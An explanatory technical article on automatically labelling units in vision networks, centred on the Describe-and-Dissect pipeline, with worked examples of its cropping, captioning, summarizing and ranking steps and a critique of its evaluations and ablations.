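# Labelling vision units by captioning their exemplars and summarizing the captions

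## What the pipelines label and what they are built from

A vision network is a neural network that takes in an image and returns an answer about it, most often a category such as "sea lion" or "kitchen". A typical network has thousands of small components arranged in layers, and each component produces a number that is high for some images and low for others. The components' roles form during training without anyone assigning them, so anyone who wants to know what a component responds to has to work it out afterwards. Doing this by hand gives good descriptions but takes a lot of work, so since 2017 researchers have built programs that attach a short text label to each component in a network.

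Programs in one family need no training of their own. They collect the images that activate a component most strongly, caption each image with an existing model, use a language model to condense the captions into a few possible labels, and check those labels against the component's behaviour. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) introduced one such pipeline, called Describe-and-Dissect.

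### Units, activations and exemplars

The thing that receives a label is called a unit. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a unit as anything that returns a single number for each input to the network, such as a neuron or a weighted combination of neurons. The definition also covers a cell in a monkey's visual cortex or a voxel (a small cube of tissue in a brain scan), once someone has fitted a model that predicts its response from the image.

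The most common unit in this literature is a channel of a convolutional network. Each channel applies the same small filter at every position of the image, which produces a grid of numbers called an activation map, with high values where the image matches the filter. Sorting images by how strongly they activate the channel requires reducing each map to one value, usually its mean or maximum.

Whether a channel's map is reduced to its maximum or its mean can change which images rank highest. Suppose the map has four by four positions and the channel responds to the colour orange. A photograph of a small, bright orange ball gives 8 at one position and 0 at the other fifteen, so its maximum is 8 and its mean is 0.5. A faded orange wall gives 2 everywhere, so its maximum and mean are both 2. The ball ranks first by maximum, but the wall ranks first by mean. Bai and colleagues use the mean and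 note that "max gives different sets of results". A comparison between two labelling methods can therefore favour the method that used the same reduction as the people who picked the images for the raters.

The probe dataset is the collection of images to sort, and it needs no labels. A common choice is the 50,000 validation images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into a thousand categories. The top-ranked images, often ten or fifteen of them, are the unit's exemplars. Some pipelines also crop the region of an image where the activation map is high and rank the crop as a separate image. Because exemplars can only come from the probe dataset, a unit that responds to coral will have odd and misleading exemplars in a dataset of street scenes.

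### From exemplars to a ranked label

A hypothetical unit responds to orange surfaces, and its exemplars show a pile of oranges, a traffic cone, a basketball, a monk in a robe and a tent in the snow.

The captioner, an image-to-text model, describes each picture with no information about the unit or the other exemplars. It might return "a pile of oranges at a market", "an orange traffic cone on a road", "a basketball on a gym floor", "a monk in an orange robe" and "an orange tent in the snow". The basketball caption omits the colour, and every caption names objects or places that are irrelevant to the unit. Describe-and-Dissect uses BLIP as its captioner.

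The summarizer, a language model (GPT-3.5 Turbo in Describe-and-Dissect), then receives the five captions, without the images, and an instruction to state what most of them have in common. It generates several candidate labels, such as "orange objects", "outdoor equipment" and "market and street scenes". This stage turns descriptions of single images into a description of the unit. When Bai and colleagues removed the summarizer, a real unit with an orange theme got the label "pile of oranges", which was true of only one of the exemplars they show.

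In the ranking step, a text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion generates a handful of pictures for each candidate. The program feeds these pictures to the network under study and records how strongly each one activates the unit. Pictures of orange objects activate it reliably. Pictures of outdoor equipment include green tents and blue rucksacks, which do not, so that candidate ranks lower. The ranking step can reject a poor candidate but cannot add a missing one. If the captions had not mentioned colour, the summarizer would have had no basis for proposing it.

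The remaining model, CLIP, serves mostly as a measuring device. It consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a vector, a long list of numbers. OpenAI trained the two together on images paired with text, so that an image and its own text end up pointing in similar directions and mismatched pairs do not. The closeness of two vectors u and v is their cosine similarity,

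cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which reaches 1 when they point the same way. Since images and texts share one space, the same formula compares a text with an image, two images, or two texts. All three uses occur in work on unit labels, and "CLIP similarity" covers them all.

### Why open-ended labels

The first automatic method chose labels from a fixed list of concepts. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) assembled Broden, a dataset in which most images are marked pixel by pixel for objects, parts, materials and colours. They gave each unit the concept whose marked regions best overlapped the regions where the unit's activation was high. They noted that a unit matching a concept absent from Broden will score badly, even if the concept is clear to a person.

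*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) labels units without annotated images. The user can supply a word list or use the default, the 20,000 most common English words. The program then picks the word whose CLIP similarity to the probe images best matches the unit's activations on those images.

Methods that choose a unit's label from a fixed list can only give labels already on that list. A list of single words can include "orange" but not "orange and black stripes", and describing units in the middle layers of a network often takes a longer phrase like this. MILAN writes free text, but it is a decoder that has to be trained on human descriptions of units. Captioning pipelines are meant to produce free text without those descriptions.

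CLIP-Dissect also introduced a way of scoring labels that later work has kept. Each unit in a network's final layer stands for one category, so the category's name is the correct label, and a proposed label can be scored by its CLIP similarity to that name. But the scores depend on the encoder. For the final layer of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, Oikarinen and Weng found that the same Network Dissection labels had an average similarity to the correct names of 0.69 with CLIP's text encoder and 0.30 with a different sentence encoder. Only scores from the same encoder are therefore worth comparing, and a CLIP similarity of 0.7 between two short texts does not mean that a label is 70 per cent right.

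### Polysemantic and abstract units

Some units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a unit in the network InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They checked whether these shared some subtle feature by generating images that maximise the unit's activation, and the images showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things. An accurate label for a polysemantic unit lists the different things it responds to, joined by "or".

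An abstract unit has one meaning, but it is a pattern, a layout or a general idea rather than an object one could name. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) documents fifteen units in an early layer of InceptionV1 that respond to fine detail on one side and smoothness on the other. One unit's exemplars include the latticework of a microphone, the tiny head feathers of a hummingbird and the rubber dots on a laptop's pointing stick, many against a blurred background. A captioner would presumably describe a microphone, a bird and a laptop. None of the captions would then include what the exemplars share, and the summarizer would have to guess it from a list of objects or give a vague summary.

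### Three tests of a label

There are three different things one can ask of a finished label, and published evaluations have not always kept them apart.

In the exemplar test, researchers check whether the label fits the unit's exemplars, usually by showing the top images to paid raters. This has been the standard method since Network Dissection.

The prediction test asks whether the label predicts the unit's activations on all images, including those that activate it weakly or not at all. Someone, or a model similar to CLIP, goes through the images and estimates for each image i how likely it is that the label applies, c_i. The score is the correlation between these estimates and the real activations a_i over all N images,

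r = (1/N) Σ (a_i − ā)(c_i − c̄) / (σ_a σ_c),

where ā and c̄ are the means and σ_a and σ_c the standard deviations. A perfect label scores 1 and a useless one about 0.

The generated-image test checks whether new images made from the label activate the unit. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) turned this into a benchmark by comparing the unit's activations on generated images with its activations on ordinary photographs. A pipeline with the ranking step described above should do well on this test because it has already used something similar to choose its label.

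An example from Oikarinen and colleagues shows how a label can pass one test and fail another. A unit responds to pets, and the probe dataset has six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit is active on the two dogs and the cat.

| Label | Share of active images that fit the label | Share of images fitting the label that activate the unit | Overlap across all six images |
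|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The exemplar test measures only recall, the first column of numbers, where "animal" scores as high as "pet", so labels that are too general pass. The generated-image test behaves like precision, the next column. Every picture of a dog activates the unit, so "dog" gets a perfect score even though it leaves out cats, and labels that are too narrow can pass this way. Only a measure that includes every image, such as the overlap in the last column or the correlation used in the prediction test, gives "pet" alone the highest score.

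The same weakness appears on real units. Oikarinen and colleagues made correct labels too general by marking random extra images as fitting until the number of fitting images doubled. Recall did not fall for any unit. They also tested how well each measure separated correct from incorrect labels on units with known functions. Correlation scored highest, at 0.88 where 1 is perfect, and recall scored 0.67.

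Narrow labels do the most harm on polysemantic units. The label "cat faces" would do well on the generated-image test for the InceptionV1 unit above, since pictures of cat faces activate it, but the test would miss the unit's response to cars. The exemplar test may miss it too if the top images show only one of the meanings. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) found a unit in ResNet-50 whose strongest activations come from snow and skiing and whose weaker ones come from dog-like animals, so a label built from exemplars alone would leave out the animals.

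How much the weaker activations matter depends partly on how they affect the network's output. Oikarinen and Weng set each unit of ResNet-50 to zero in turn and measured how the network's accuracy and error changed on every validation image. On average, the fifteen images that activated a unit most accounted for 0.26 per cent of its total effect, and the top tenth of all images for 31 per cent. Fifteen images are 0.03 per cent of the 50,000 in the validation set, so an exemplar has more than eight times the effect of an average image. That makes exemplars a sensible place to start, but most of a unit's effect comes from other images.

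Describe-and-Dissect scored higher than CLIP-Dissect in one human evaluation and lower in another. Bai and colleagues showed raters the ten top images of each unit along with labels from four methods. For ResNet-50, the raters gave Describe-and-Dissect an average of 4.15 out of 5, against 3.67 for CLIP-Dissect, and chose its label as the best about half the time. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, then ran the prediction test with human raters. Having three people check every image for one label would have cost about $600, so they sampled 90 images per label and corrected for the sampling. CLIP-Dissect had an average correlation of 0.160, against 0.120 for Describe-and-Dissect. Linear Explanations, which picks from a fixed list but fits the whole range of activations, reached 0.195.

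Most of that gap comes from one of the two networks, a vision transformer, on which CLIP-Dissect scored about twice as high. On ResNet-50, the two methods scored nearly the same. The retest covered only late layers, and it ran Describe-and-Dissect with the language model Llama 3.1 instead of GPT-3.5, a change that Oikarinen and colleagues expected to do no harm. They attributed the weak results of methods based on language models to labels that fit the top images too narrowly and to quality that varied considerably between units.

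## Describe-and-Dissect step by step

Bai and colleagues posted Describe-and-Dissect in 2024 and published the final version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. Most of their experiments label units in two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and the smaller ResNet-18 trained on Places365, a dataset of scene photographs. Their probe dataset combines the ImageNet validation images with those in Broden.

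Describe-and-Dissect labels one unit at a time. It uses four external models (BLIP, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Stable Diffusion and CLIP), and a user can replace any of them with a newer one without retraining anything.

### Adding crops to the probe dataset

A captioner describes a whole picture, but a unit often responds to only part of it. If a unit responds to dogs and one of its exemplars shows a street with a dog in the corner, BLIP may well describe the street. Cropping the exemplar to the region where the activation map is high gives BLIP a picture of the dog.

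To do this, the program has to decide which values in the map count as high. It uses Otsu's method, a technique from 1979 for separating the foreground of a grey image from its background. Any threshold splits the positions of the map into a foreground above it and a background below it. Otsu's method picks the threshold that gives the largest value of

σ² = W_b W_f (μ_b − μ_f)²,

where W_b and W_f are the shares of positions in the background and the foreground, and μ_b and μ_f are the mean activations of the two groups.

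Suppose a map has sixteen positions, ten with the value 0, four with the value 2 and two with the value 9. A threshold between 0 and 2 puts six positions in the foreground, with a mean of 4.33, and gives 0.625 × 0.375 × 18.8 = 4.4. A threshold between 2 and 9 puts the two strongest positions in the foreground and gives 0.875 × 0.125 × 71.0 = 7.8. The program therefore uses the higher threshold, which puts the four positions with the weak response of 2 in the background.

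It then draws a rectangle around each foreground region and cuts the rectangles out of the original photograph, starting with the largest regions. It skips any rectangle that overlaps too much with an earlier one, so that a single object does not produce nearly identical crops.

The whole images stay in the probe dataset alongside the crops. Bai and colleagues contrast this with FALCON, an earlier labelling method that used crops alone and tended to miss concepts visible only in the whole image. The exemplars are the K images, whole or cropped, with the highest mean activation. A photograph and its crop can both be exemplars, so one scene can supply two of the captions.

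Using the mean activation favors large, spread-out patterns. Cropping only partly corrects this, because the program crops only images that already activate the unit strongly. A photograph of a small, bright orange ball has a low mean activation, so it may never be cropped, even if a crop of the ball would have been one of the best exemplars.

### From captions to five candidate labels

BLIP captions each exemplar separately. GPT-3.5 Turbo then works on the captions in two stages, with a different instruction for each.

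In the first stage, GPT is instructed to turn each caption into a concise label that "simplifies the following description and deletes any unnecessary details". Bai and colleagues added this stage because BLIP's captions often include details that distract from the main idea. But GPT shortens each caption separately, so it cannot use what the exemplars have in common to decide which details to keep. "An orange tent in the snow" could become "tent in snow", which loses the detail that matters for a unit that responds to orange. Shortening probably favours the main object in a picture over its colour, texture or surroundings, and so works better for units that respond to objects than for other units.

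In the second stage, GPT receives the shortened captions together and generates a label of one to five words. Its instructions are to cover "most, not necessarily all, of the conceptual similarities" and not simply repeat the descriptions.

The word "most" in the instruction lets GPT ignore a stray exemplar or a bad caption. If GPT had to cover every caption, one odd picture could lead to a label as vague as "various objects". But GPT can also leave out a less common meaning, which is a problem for polysemantic units. If seven exemplars show snow and three show dogs, "snowy scenes" follows the instruction but omits the dogs.

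The five-word limit keeps labels readable and gives Stable Diffusion a simple prompt. It also rules out some accurate descriptions, such as the ten-word "Fine detail on one side and smoothness on the other" for the high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1. Forbidding GPT from repeating the captions pushes it towards labels that are more general than any single caption.

The instruction includes two worked examples, each with five captions and the similarity that a person identified in them. One example is labelled "multicolored textiles". Four of its captions describe purple, brown or beige backgrounds, most of them with a soft or rough texture, and the other describes a white windmill with a red door, so the example shows GPT that it may ignore a caption that does not fit. It also encourages GPT to infer things the captions don't state, since only one caption mentions a fabric (linen)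 and none mentions textiles. Such a guess can improve a label when the captions miss what the images share, but it can also introduce something that is not in the images.

The other label is "red-themed scenes". Its captions describe a girl in a red tractor, a toy car on a red ottoman, a red dress, a red Chevrolet and a red spool of cable. These objects have little in common, so GPT has to find the similarity in the adjectives. The example favours colour labels, and its wording seems to carry over into the results. Bai and colleagues show fourteen labels for units in the two earliest layers they examined in ResNet-50, using the small images of CIFAR-100 as the probe dataset. Half contain the word "themed", including "blue-themed designs" and "green-themed imagery". Units in early layers often do respond to colour, so these labels may be correct, but the phrasing probably comes from the example.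 Neither example's label describes shape, position or layout.

The instruction asks for one label, so the five candidates are presumably five answers to the same request. They can be almost identical. When Bai and colleagues tried BLIP-2, a newer captioner, all five candidates for one unit were "school bus transportation". If such a label is wrong, the ranking step has no alternatives to test.

In *Automated Natural Language Explanation of Deep Visual Neurons with Large Models*, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2023) use GPT-3 to write a vocabulary of visual features for each category in a dataset before they look at the exemplars. They then use CLIP to match this vocabulary to image patches, with no captioner or generated images. They find the patches by covering different parts of each exemplar in turn and recording where this changes the unit's activation most. The label is the phrase with the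 highest average CLIP similarity to the patches, such as "a clock face with numbers or markings". These phrases are more detailed than single words, but the vocabulary is still fixed and limited to the features GPT-3 lists for the categories.

### How the ranking step scores a candidate

Stable Diffusion draws Q = 10 images for each of the N = 5 candidates. The program runs all fifty through the network and sorts them by the unit's mean activation, so that the image with rank 1 activates the unit most. For each candidate j it takes the ranks r₁ to r₅ of that candidate's five best images and averages their squares:

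R_j = (r₁² + r₂² + r₃² + r₄² + r₅²) / 5.

A low R_j means that the candidate's images activate the unit strongly compared with the other candidates' images. The program then ranks the five candidates from lowest to highest R_j.

The other ingredient is E_j, the mean CLIP similarity between the candidate's generated images and the unit's exemplars. The general formula uses only the t generated images that activate the unit most, but Bai and colleagues set t to 10, so every image counts. The final score is

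score_j = (N − place of candidate j) × E_j,

and the candidate with the highest score becomes the label. With five candidates, the multipliers are 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0.

Suppose a unit responds to the color orange, and most of its exemplars happen to show fruit stalls. Candidate A is "orange objects" and candidate B is "fruit market stalls". The other three candidates do worse than both.

| | A: "orange objects" | B: "fruit market stalls" |
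|---|---|---|
| Ranks of the five best images | 1, 2, 4, 5, 9 | 3, 6, 7, 8, 10 |
| Mean squared rank | 25.4 | 51.6 |
| Place among the five candidates | 1 | 2 |
| Multiplier | 4 | 3 |
| Mean CLIP similarity to the exemplars | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Score | 2.40 | 2.55 |

B scores highest, although A's images activate the unit more. A second-ranked candidate outscores the first if its similarity is more than a third higher, and a third-ranked candidate needs more than twice the first's similarity to do so. The last-ranked candidate always scores zero, however closely its images resemble the exemplars.

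Stable Diffusion sometimes fails to draw what the text describes. Using only the five best images keeps a correct label from losing because of two or three such failures. But this also helps labels that are too broad. If "outdoor equipment" produces five orange tents and five green ones, only the orange tents determine its R_j. If all ten images counted, the green ones would worsen its score.

Squaring the ranks favours candidates with consistent ranks. Suppose one candidate's best images rank 1, 2, 3, 5 and 23, and another's rank 4, 6, 7, 8 and 9. Both have a mean rank of 6.8, but their mean squared ranks are 113.6 and 49.2, so the second candidate places higher even though the first has four of the top five images. Bai and colleagues chose squares to separate the candidates more clearly, though volunteers gave similar ratings to labels from this formula and from two simpler ones.

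The multiplier depends only on the order of the candidates, so it is the same whether the best candidate's images activate the unit ten times as strongly as the next candidate's or only slightly more. Describe-and-Dissect also always selects a candidate, even if none of the fifty images activates the unit much. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) instead tests labels on generated images against an absolute standard. Its activation rate is the share of a label's generated images that activate the unit above a threshold set at the top 1 per cent of the unit's activations. A rate near zero for every candidate would suggest that all of them are wrong, which the ranks in Describe-and-Dissect cannot show.

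The ranking step can use candidate labels from any source. Bai and colleagues suggest using it to choose among the best few labels from Network Dissection, MILAN or CLIP-Dissect, and they also use it to give one unit several labels.

### The dispute over generated images

Bai and colleagues test the candidate labels on newly generated images instead of images from the probe dataset, because unrelated features can happen to appear together in a probe dataset. If nearly all the orange things in it are fruit on market stalls, its images offer little evidence on whether a unit responds to the colour or to the stalls. Stable Diffusion can generate orange cars and orange curtains, and a unit that responds to the colour should respond to those too.

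The similarity term E_j partly undoes this. It is higher for candidates whose images look like the exemplars, including in ways the exemplars are alike only by accident. In the worked example, the ranks correctly favour "orange objects", but the similarity to a set of fruit stalls reverses the result. Bai and colleagues combine similarity with the ranks because similarity alone takes no account of how strongly the new images activate the unit. Even so, when candidates score closely, a coincidence in the probe dataset can still decide which one is chosen.

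The main objection to the generated images is that they differ from the photographs the network was trained on. A unit might respond to photographs of cars but only weakly to Stable Diffusion's images of cars because of a difference in texture or lighting. A candidate label could then lose because of how its images were generated. Bai and colleagues reply that a label should explain the unit's behaviour on all inputs. A unit labelled "car" should respond to every kind of car, and if it does not, a more specific label would be better.

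This is a reasonable standard for a finished label, but a less convincing defence of the ranking step. If the unit responds only to photographed cars, the more specific label would be something like "cars in photographs". The summarizer is very unlikely to propose that, because every caption it receives describes a photograph. The program has to choose among its five candidates, so if "car" is the best of them, rejecting it for failing on generated cars makes the result worse.

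Sen Sarma, Hitzler and Vasserman (2026) give direct evidence in *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* that units can respond differently to real and generated images. They trained a convolutional network to recognise scenes, attached labels to units in its 64-unit last hidden layer, and confirmed 24 of the labels with images from the web. For each real test image, they used a version of Stable Diffusion to generate a matching one from a prompt that named the scene and its objects. They compared how strongly the two images activated units whose labels matched an object in the real image. The real image activated the unit more strongly in 66 per cent of 890 pairs, where 50 per cent would mean no consistent difference.

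Some of that gap could come from objects that Stable Diffusion left out of its images. To keep the content closer, Sen Sarma and colleagues also used an older version of Stable Diffusion to alter the real image instead of generating one from scratch. The real image still came out ahead in 74 per cent of 885 pairs, so missing objects probably don't explain the whole gap. Blurring and JPEG compression did not fully account for it either, and another image generator, FLUX.1, gave comparable results.

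Describe-and-Dissect reports a much higher figure, 96 per cent, for cases in which the real image brought the unit to at least 80 per cent of its maximum. This figure is weaker evidence about generated images, because an image selected for its very high activation will usually activate the unit more than any other image, including another photograph of the same thing.

If generated images activate a unit less than photographs would, the outcome in Describe-and-Dissect would not necessarily change. The ranking step compares generated images only with each other, so if all fifty activate the unit 20 per cent less, their ranks stay the same. The ranks change only if activation drops more for some candidates than for others, for example because Stable Diffusion draws fruit more convincingly than woven fabric. The activation rate in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* is more sensitive to a general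 drop, because weaker activations push images below a fixed threshold even when the label is correct.

It is less clear whether the loss is uneven in this way. In *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*, Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) compared real and generated images of 41 concepts, including textures, materials and objects, using three text-to-image models and four networks trained on ImageNet. For each concept, they used real and generated images separately to calculate the direction in which the concept's images shift a layer's activations away from those for unrelated images. They also measured how much the concept seemed to contribute to a related category, such as "dotted" to "dalmatian". They conclude that text-to-image models are a promising shortcut for this kind of analysis, but that relying on generated images still raises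 open questions.

Astolfi and colleagues also cite earlier work in which generated images matched real ones less well for complex concepts such as three-dimensional objects. If that holds for Stable Diffusion, candidates that name simple textures have an advantage over those that name complicated objects. Astolfi and colleagues add that one of their three models, GPT-Image-1, follows instructions precisely but often repeats a style. With only ten images per candidate, a repeated style would narrow the test, because ten similar cars are weak evidence of how a unit responds to cars in general.

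Neither experiment measured how often a ranking of candidate labels would change if photographs replaced the generated images. One could test this by ranking the same candidates twice, once with Stable Diffusion's images and once with photographs from a web search, like those Sen Sarma and colleagues used to confirm their labels. Web photographs have coincidences too, but disagreements between the two rankings would show where the choice of images matters.

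### Cost

Describe-and-Dissect takes an average of 38.8 seconds per unit on a Tesla V100, a data-centre graphics processor. The last block of ResNet-50 ends in 2,048 channels, so labelling them all in sequence would take about 22 hours. Bai and colleagues had not optimised the program for speed and suggest spreading the work over several processors. They also point out that a user can skip the ranking step to save computation. This avoids generating fifty images per unit but leaves no check on whether the summarizer's label matches what activates the unit.

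## Swapping and removing the parts of Describe-and-Dissect

An ablation experiment removes or replaces one part of a system to see how the results change. Bai and colleagues ran at least one for each stage of Describe-and-Dissect, mostly on ResNet-50, but the number of units and the way of judging the labels vary a lot across these experiments.

| Change to the pipeline | Units compared | How they judged the labels |
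|---|---|---|
| No crops in the probe dataset | A few examples | Inspection |
| CLIP and a word list instead of BLIP | All 1,000 in the final layer | Similarity to the category name |
| BLIP-2 instead of BLIP | 200 in four intermediate layers | Similarity between the two labels |
| No summarizer | Two examples | Inspection |
| GPT-4 Turbo or LLaMA2 instead of GPT-3.5 Turbo | 26 in the final layer | Similarity to the category name |
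| No ranking step | 200 in four intermediate layers | Human ratings |
| Simpler scoring formulas | 200 in four intermediate layers | Human ratings |

Only the final-layer experiments have a known correct answer.

### Cropping

To test the crops, Bai and colleagues ran the pipeline on whole images alone. In the examples they show, the labels then included details of the exemplars that had little to do with the unit, and adding the crops removed these from the labels. The paper presents these as examples where cropping helps, so they show that it can help, but not how often it does or how often it makes a label worse.

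Using crops alone causes the opposite problem in two more examples. For a unit in the first layer, the crops show only the colour blue, and the water theme is visible only in the whole images. For a unit in the third layer, the crops are so tight that BLIP tends to caption them wrongly, while two whole images make it clearer that the unit responds to dogs.

Even with the whole images kept in the probe dataset, a unit could end up with mostly crops as exemplars, which Bai and colleagues wanted to avoid. Cutting away the parts of a picture that don't activate a unit usually raises the mean activation, so crops probably outrank the photographs they came from. *LINE* (2026) later attributed misleading exemplars and overly broad labels to cropping.

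To avoid near-identical crops, Bai and colleagues set a limit on overlap, which they give as 4. But they measure overlap as the shared area divided by the combined area, which can never exceed 1. If 4 is not a misprint, the rule excludes no crops, and a single object can supply several exemplars.

### The captioner

In one test, Bai and colleagues replaced BLIP with CLIP and CLIP-Dissect's default word list. CLIP matched each exemplar to the closest word, and GPT-3.5 summarized these words instead of captions. Over the whole final layer, the labels' average CLIP similarity to the category names was 0.7583, compared with 0.7598 when using BLIP. The gaps were slightly larger on two other measures. With mpnet, a sentence encoder trained only on text, the averages were 0.4465 for CLIP and 0.4588 for BLIP. With BERTScore, which compares two texts word by word, they were 0.8262 for CLIP and 0.8286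 for BLIP.

A full sentence about each exemplar is hardly better than a single word in this test, but the test uses the final layer, where a word list should do best because most ImageNet categories are objects with ordinary names. Bai and colleagues left CLIP-Dissect out of their final-layer comparison with MILAN because its list can include the correct answer, which they considered an unfair advantage. The word-list captioner has the same advantage here.

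However, the scoring penalized the word list heavily when it failed to yield a concept. According to a note on the results in an earlier version of *Describe-and-Dissect* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024), final labels that expressed no concept received a similarity of zero. Such labels appeared when GPT could find nothing in common among the words. Two zeros among 1,000 labels would lower the average by about 0.0015, which is the entire gap in CLIP similarity. Excluding these failures, the word list may have done as well as BLIP or slightly better.

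Bai and colleagues compare the two captioners only by example in intermediate layers, where units more often need a phrase. They conclude that single words limit the labels too much. That is plausible, and it is the main argument for using a captioner, but they give no quantitative evidence for it in the layers where it matters most.

The other test replaced BLIP with BLIP-2. Bai and colleagues used both versions to label fifty random units from each of four intermediate layers, then compared each unit's two labels. The average CLIP similarity was 0.870, with layer averages between 0.848 and 0.891. They conclude that the pipeline is not very sensitive to the choice of captioner.

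Whether an average similarity of 0.870 is high depends on how similar unrelated labels are. It is above 0.81, the threshold beyond which Describe-and-Dissect treats two labels for the same unit as duplicates, but texts with little in common can come close to that threshold. In another experiment, Bai and colleagues compared labels for 103 units of a larger network, ResNet-152, with descriptions written by people. Labelling every unit "depictions", a word with almost no content, gave an average similarity of 0.786. Measured from that baseline, 0.870 is only about two fifths of the way to a perfect match.

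CLIP's training helps explain this. *Cross the Gap* (2025) points out that the training compares images with texts but never texts with each other, so two captions at a distance r from the same photograph can be anywhere from 0 to 2r apart. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) re-examines the evidence for this argument and attributes the higher similarities between inputs of the same kind to the "modality gap", CLIP's tendency to place images in one region of the shared space and texts in another. On either account, a similarity between two labels means little without a baseline.

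One useful baseline would be the similarity between labels for different units. Bai and colleagues calculated this for 500 random pairs of final-layer units, but used it to test whether units with similar exemplars get similar labels. They do to some extent, with a correlation of 0.44. The average label similarity for random pairs of intermediate-layer units would show how much of the 0.870 comes from phrasing that the pipeline uses for many units, such as "themed" and "scenes".

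Labelling the same units twice with BLIP would give another baseline, since Bai and colleagues mention elsewhere that GPT's labels vary slightly between runs. If two BLIP runs also had an average similarity of 0.870, switching to BLIP-2 would have made no measurable difference, whereas an average of 0.95 would mean the switch made a substantial difference.

Even with a baseline, the similarity between two labels doesn't measure their accuracy. For example, GPT might produce the same vague, incorrect label for the high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1 from either captioner's descriptions.

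The individual examples are more informative. Bai and colleagues found early-layer units for which BLIP-2 missed low-level patterns that BLIP had caught, resulting in vague candidate labels. They call this counter-intuitive because BLIP-2 is the more advanced model, but a captioner that is better at recognising objects may be less likely to mention a colour or texture. The averages are slightly lower in the first two layers (0.864 and 0.848) than in the last two (0.875 and 0.891), which fits the examples, though the differences are small.

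The rest of the pipeline may also hide differences between captioners, because much of the extra detail from a better captioner would be lost when GPT shortens the captions and condenses them into a brief label. The test therefore gives little evidence of how a better captioner would perform with different instructions to GPT.

### The summarizer

Bai and colleagues removed GPT and used BLIP's captions as the candidate labels. They give two examples of the failures that resulted. A unit with an orange theme was labelled "pile of oranges", and another unit's label repeated meaningless phrases from BLIP's caption because GPT wasn't there to remove them. Bai and colleagues add that long, repetitive captions can slow the pipeline considerably.

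The orange example also shows a limit of the ranking step, which presumably still chose among the captions. Pictures of piles of oranges would strongly activate a unit for the color orange, so the label ranks well even though it leaves out every other orange thing. The ranking step cannot combine several narrow captions into a broader label.

Without GPT, the method neither shortens each caption nor finds what the captions share. The orange example shows why finding what they share is necessary. The repetitive caption is a reason to shorten them, though shortening can lose useful details. Having GPT find what the full captions share would show whether shortening them does more good than harm.

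Bai and colleagues also let GPT-4o do the work of both BLIP and GPT-3.5, again comparing the labels only by example.

Describe-and-Dissect measured the effect of replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with two other language models on 26 units from the final layer. The last row of the table gives GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on the whole layer, taken from the main experiment.

| Summarizer | Units | CLIP similarity | mpnet similarity | BERTScore |
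|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 26 | 0.6377 | 0.1403 | 0.8172 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 26 | 0.7607 | 0.4506 | 0.8340 |
| LLaMA2 | 26 | 0.7407 | 0.4726 | 0.8105 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1,000 | 0.7598 | 0.4588 | 0.8286 |

Bai and colleagues conclude that both replacements significantly improve the labels on all measures, but even on the 26 units, LLaMA2 has a lower BERTScore than GPT-3.5. The bigger problem is that GPT-3.5 scores almost the same over the whole layer (last row) as GPT-4 Turbo does on the 26 units. The large gain therefore comes from GPT-3.5's unusually low score on this small sample.

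A score as low as 0.14 is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if the mpnet similarities in the layer were spread as widely as possible between 0 and 1, the average of 26 random units would have a standard error of about 0.10, and 0.14 is more than three standard errors below the layer's average of 0.46. Either the 26 units were not a random sample or something else about this run of GPT-3.5 was different.

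If GPT-3.5 happens to fail on these units, the experiment shows that a different language model can improve some bad labels. That would be useful, but raising the 26 units to GPT-4 Turbo's level would lift the whole-layer CLIP similarity only from 0.7598 to about 0.7630. Testing all three models on the same few hundred random units would settle the question. Cost was an obstacle at the time because GPT-4 Turbo cost twenty times as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo.

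Oikarinen and colleagues later cited this small experiment to justify using the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 in their prediction test, since the older LLaMA2 had already done better than GPT-3.5 and about as well as GPT-4 Turbo. But the experiment covered only 26 final-layer units, which is weak evidence that the summarizer can be changed safely for hidden layers, where there is no category name to find. The swap may well have been harmless, but this experiment can't rule out that it contributed to Describe-and-Dissect's low score in that study.

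### The ranking step

To test the ranking step, Bai and colleagues compared the full pipeline's label with GPT's first candidate. They used fifty random units from each of four ResNet-50 layers and collected two ratings per unit on a scale from 1 to 5. The last row below shows the full pipeline's ratings from their separate comparison of scoring formulas.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | All |
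|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate, no ranking | 3.54 | 3.77 | 4.00 | 4.02 | 3.84 |
| Full pipeline | 3.54 | 4.00 | 4.24 | 4.13 | 3.97 |
| Full pipeline in the formula test | 3.77 | 3.94 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.93 |

Ranking raised the average by 0.13 points but made no difference in the first layer. Bai and colleagues suggest that first-layer units respond to a limited range of simple things, so GPT's candidates are similar and raters like them about equally.

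The gain is small compared with the noise in the ratings. In the larger study with paid raters, the ratings for Describe-and-Dissect had a standard deviation of about 0.9. If the spread is the same here, the difference between two averages of 400 ratings would have a standard error of about 0.06, and the overall gain is about twice that. For a single layer, with averages of 100 ratings, the standard error would be about 0.13, and none of the gains reaches twice that. These are rough estimates, and the comparison could be more precise if the same people rated both labels for a unit.

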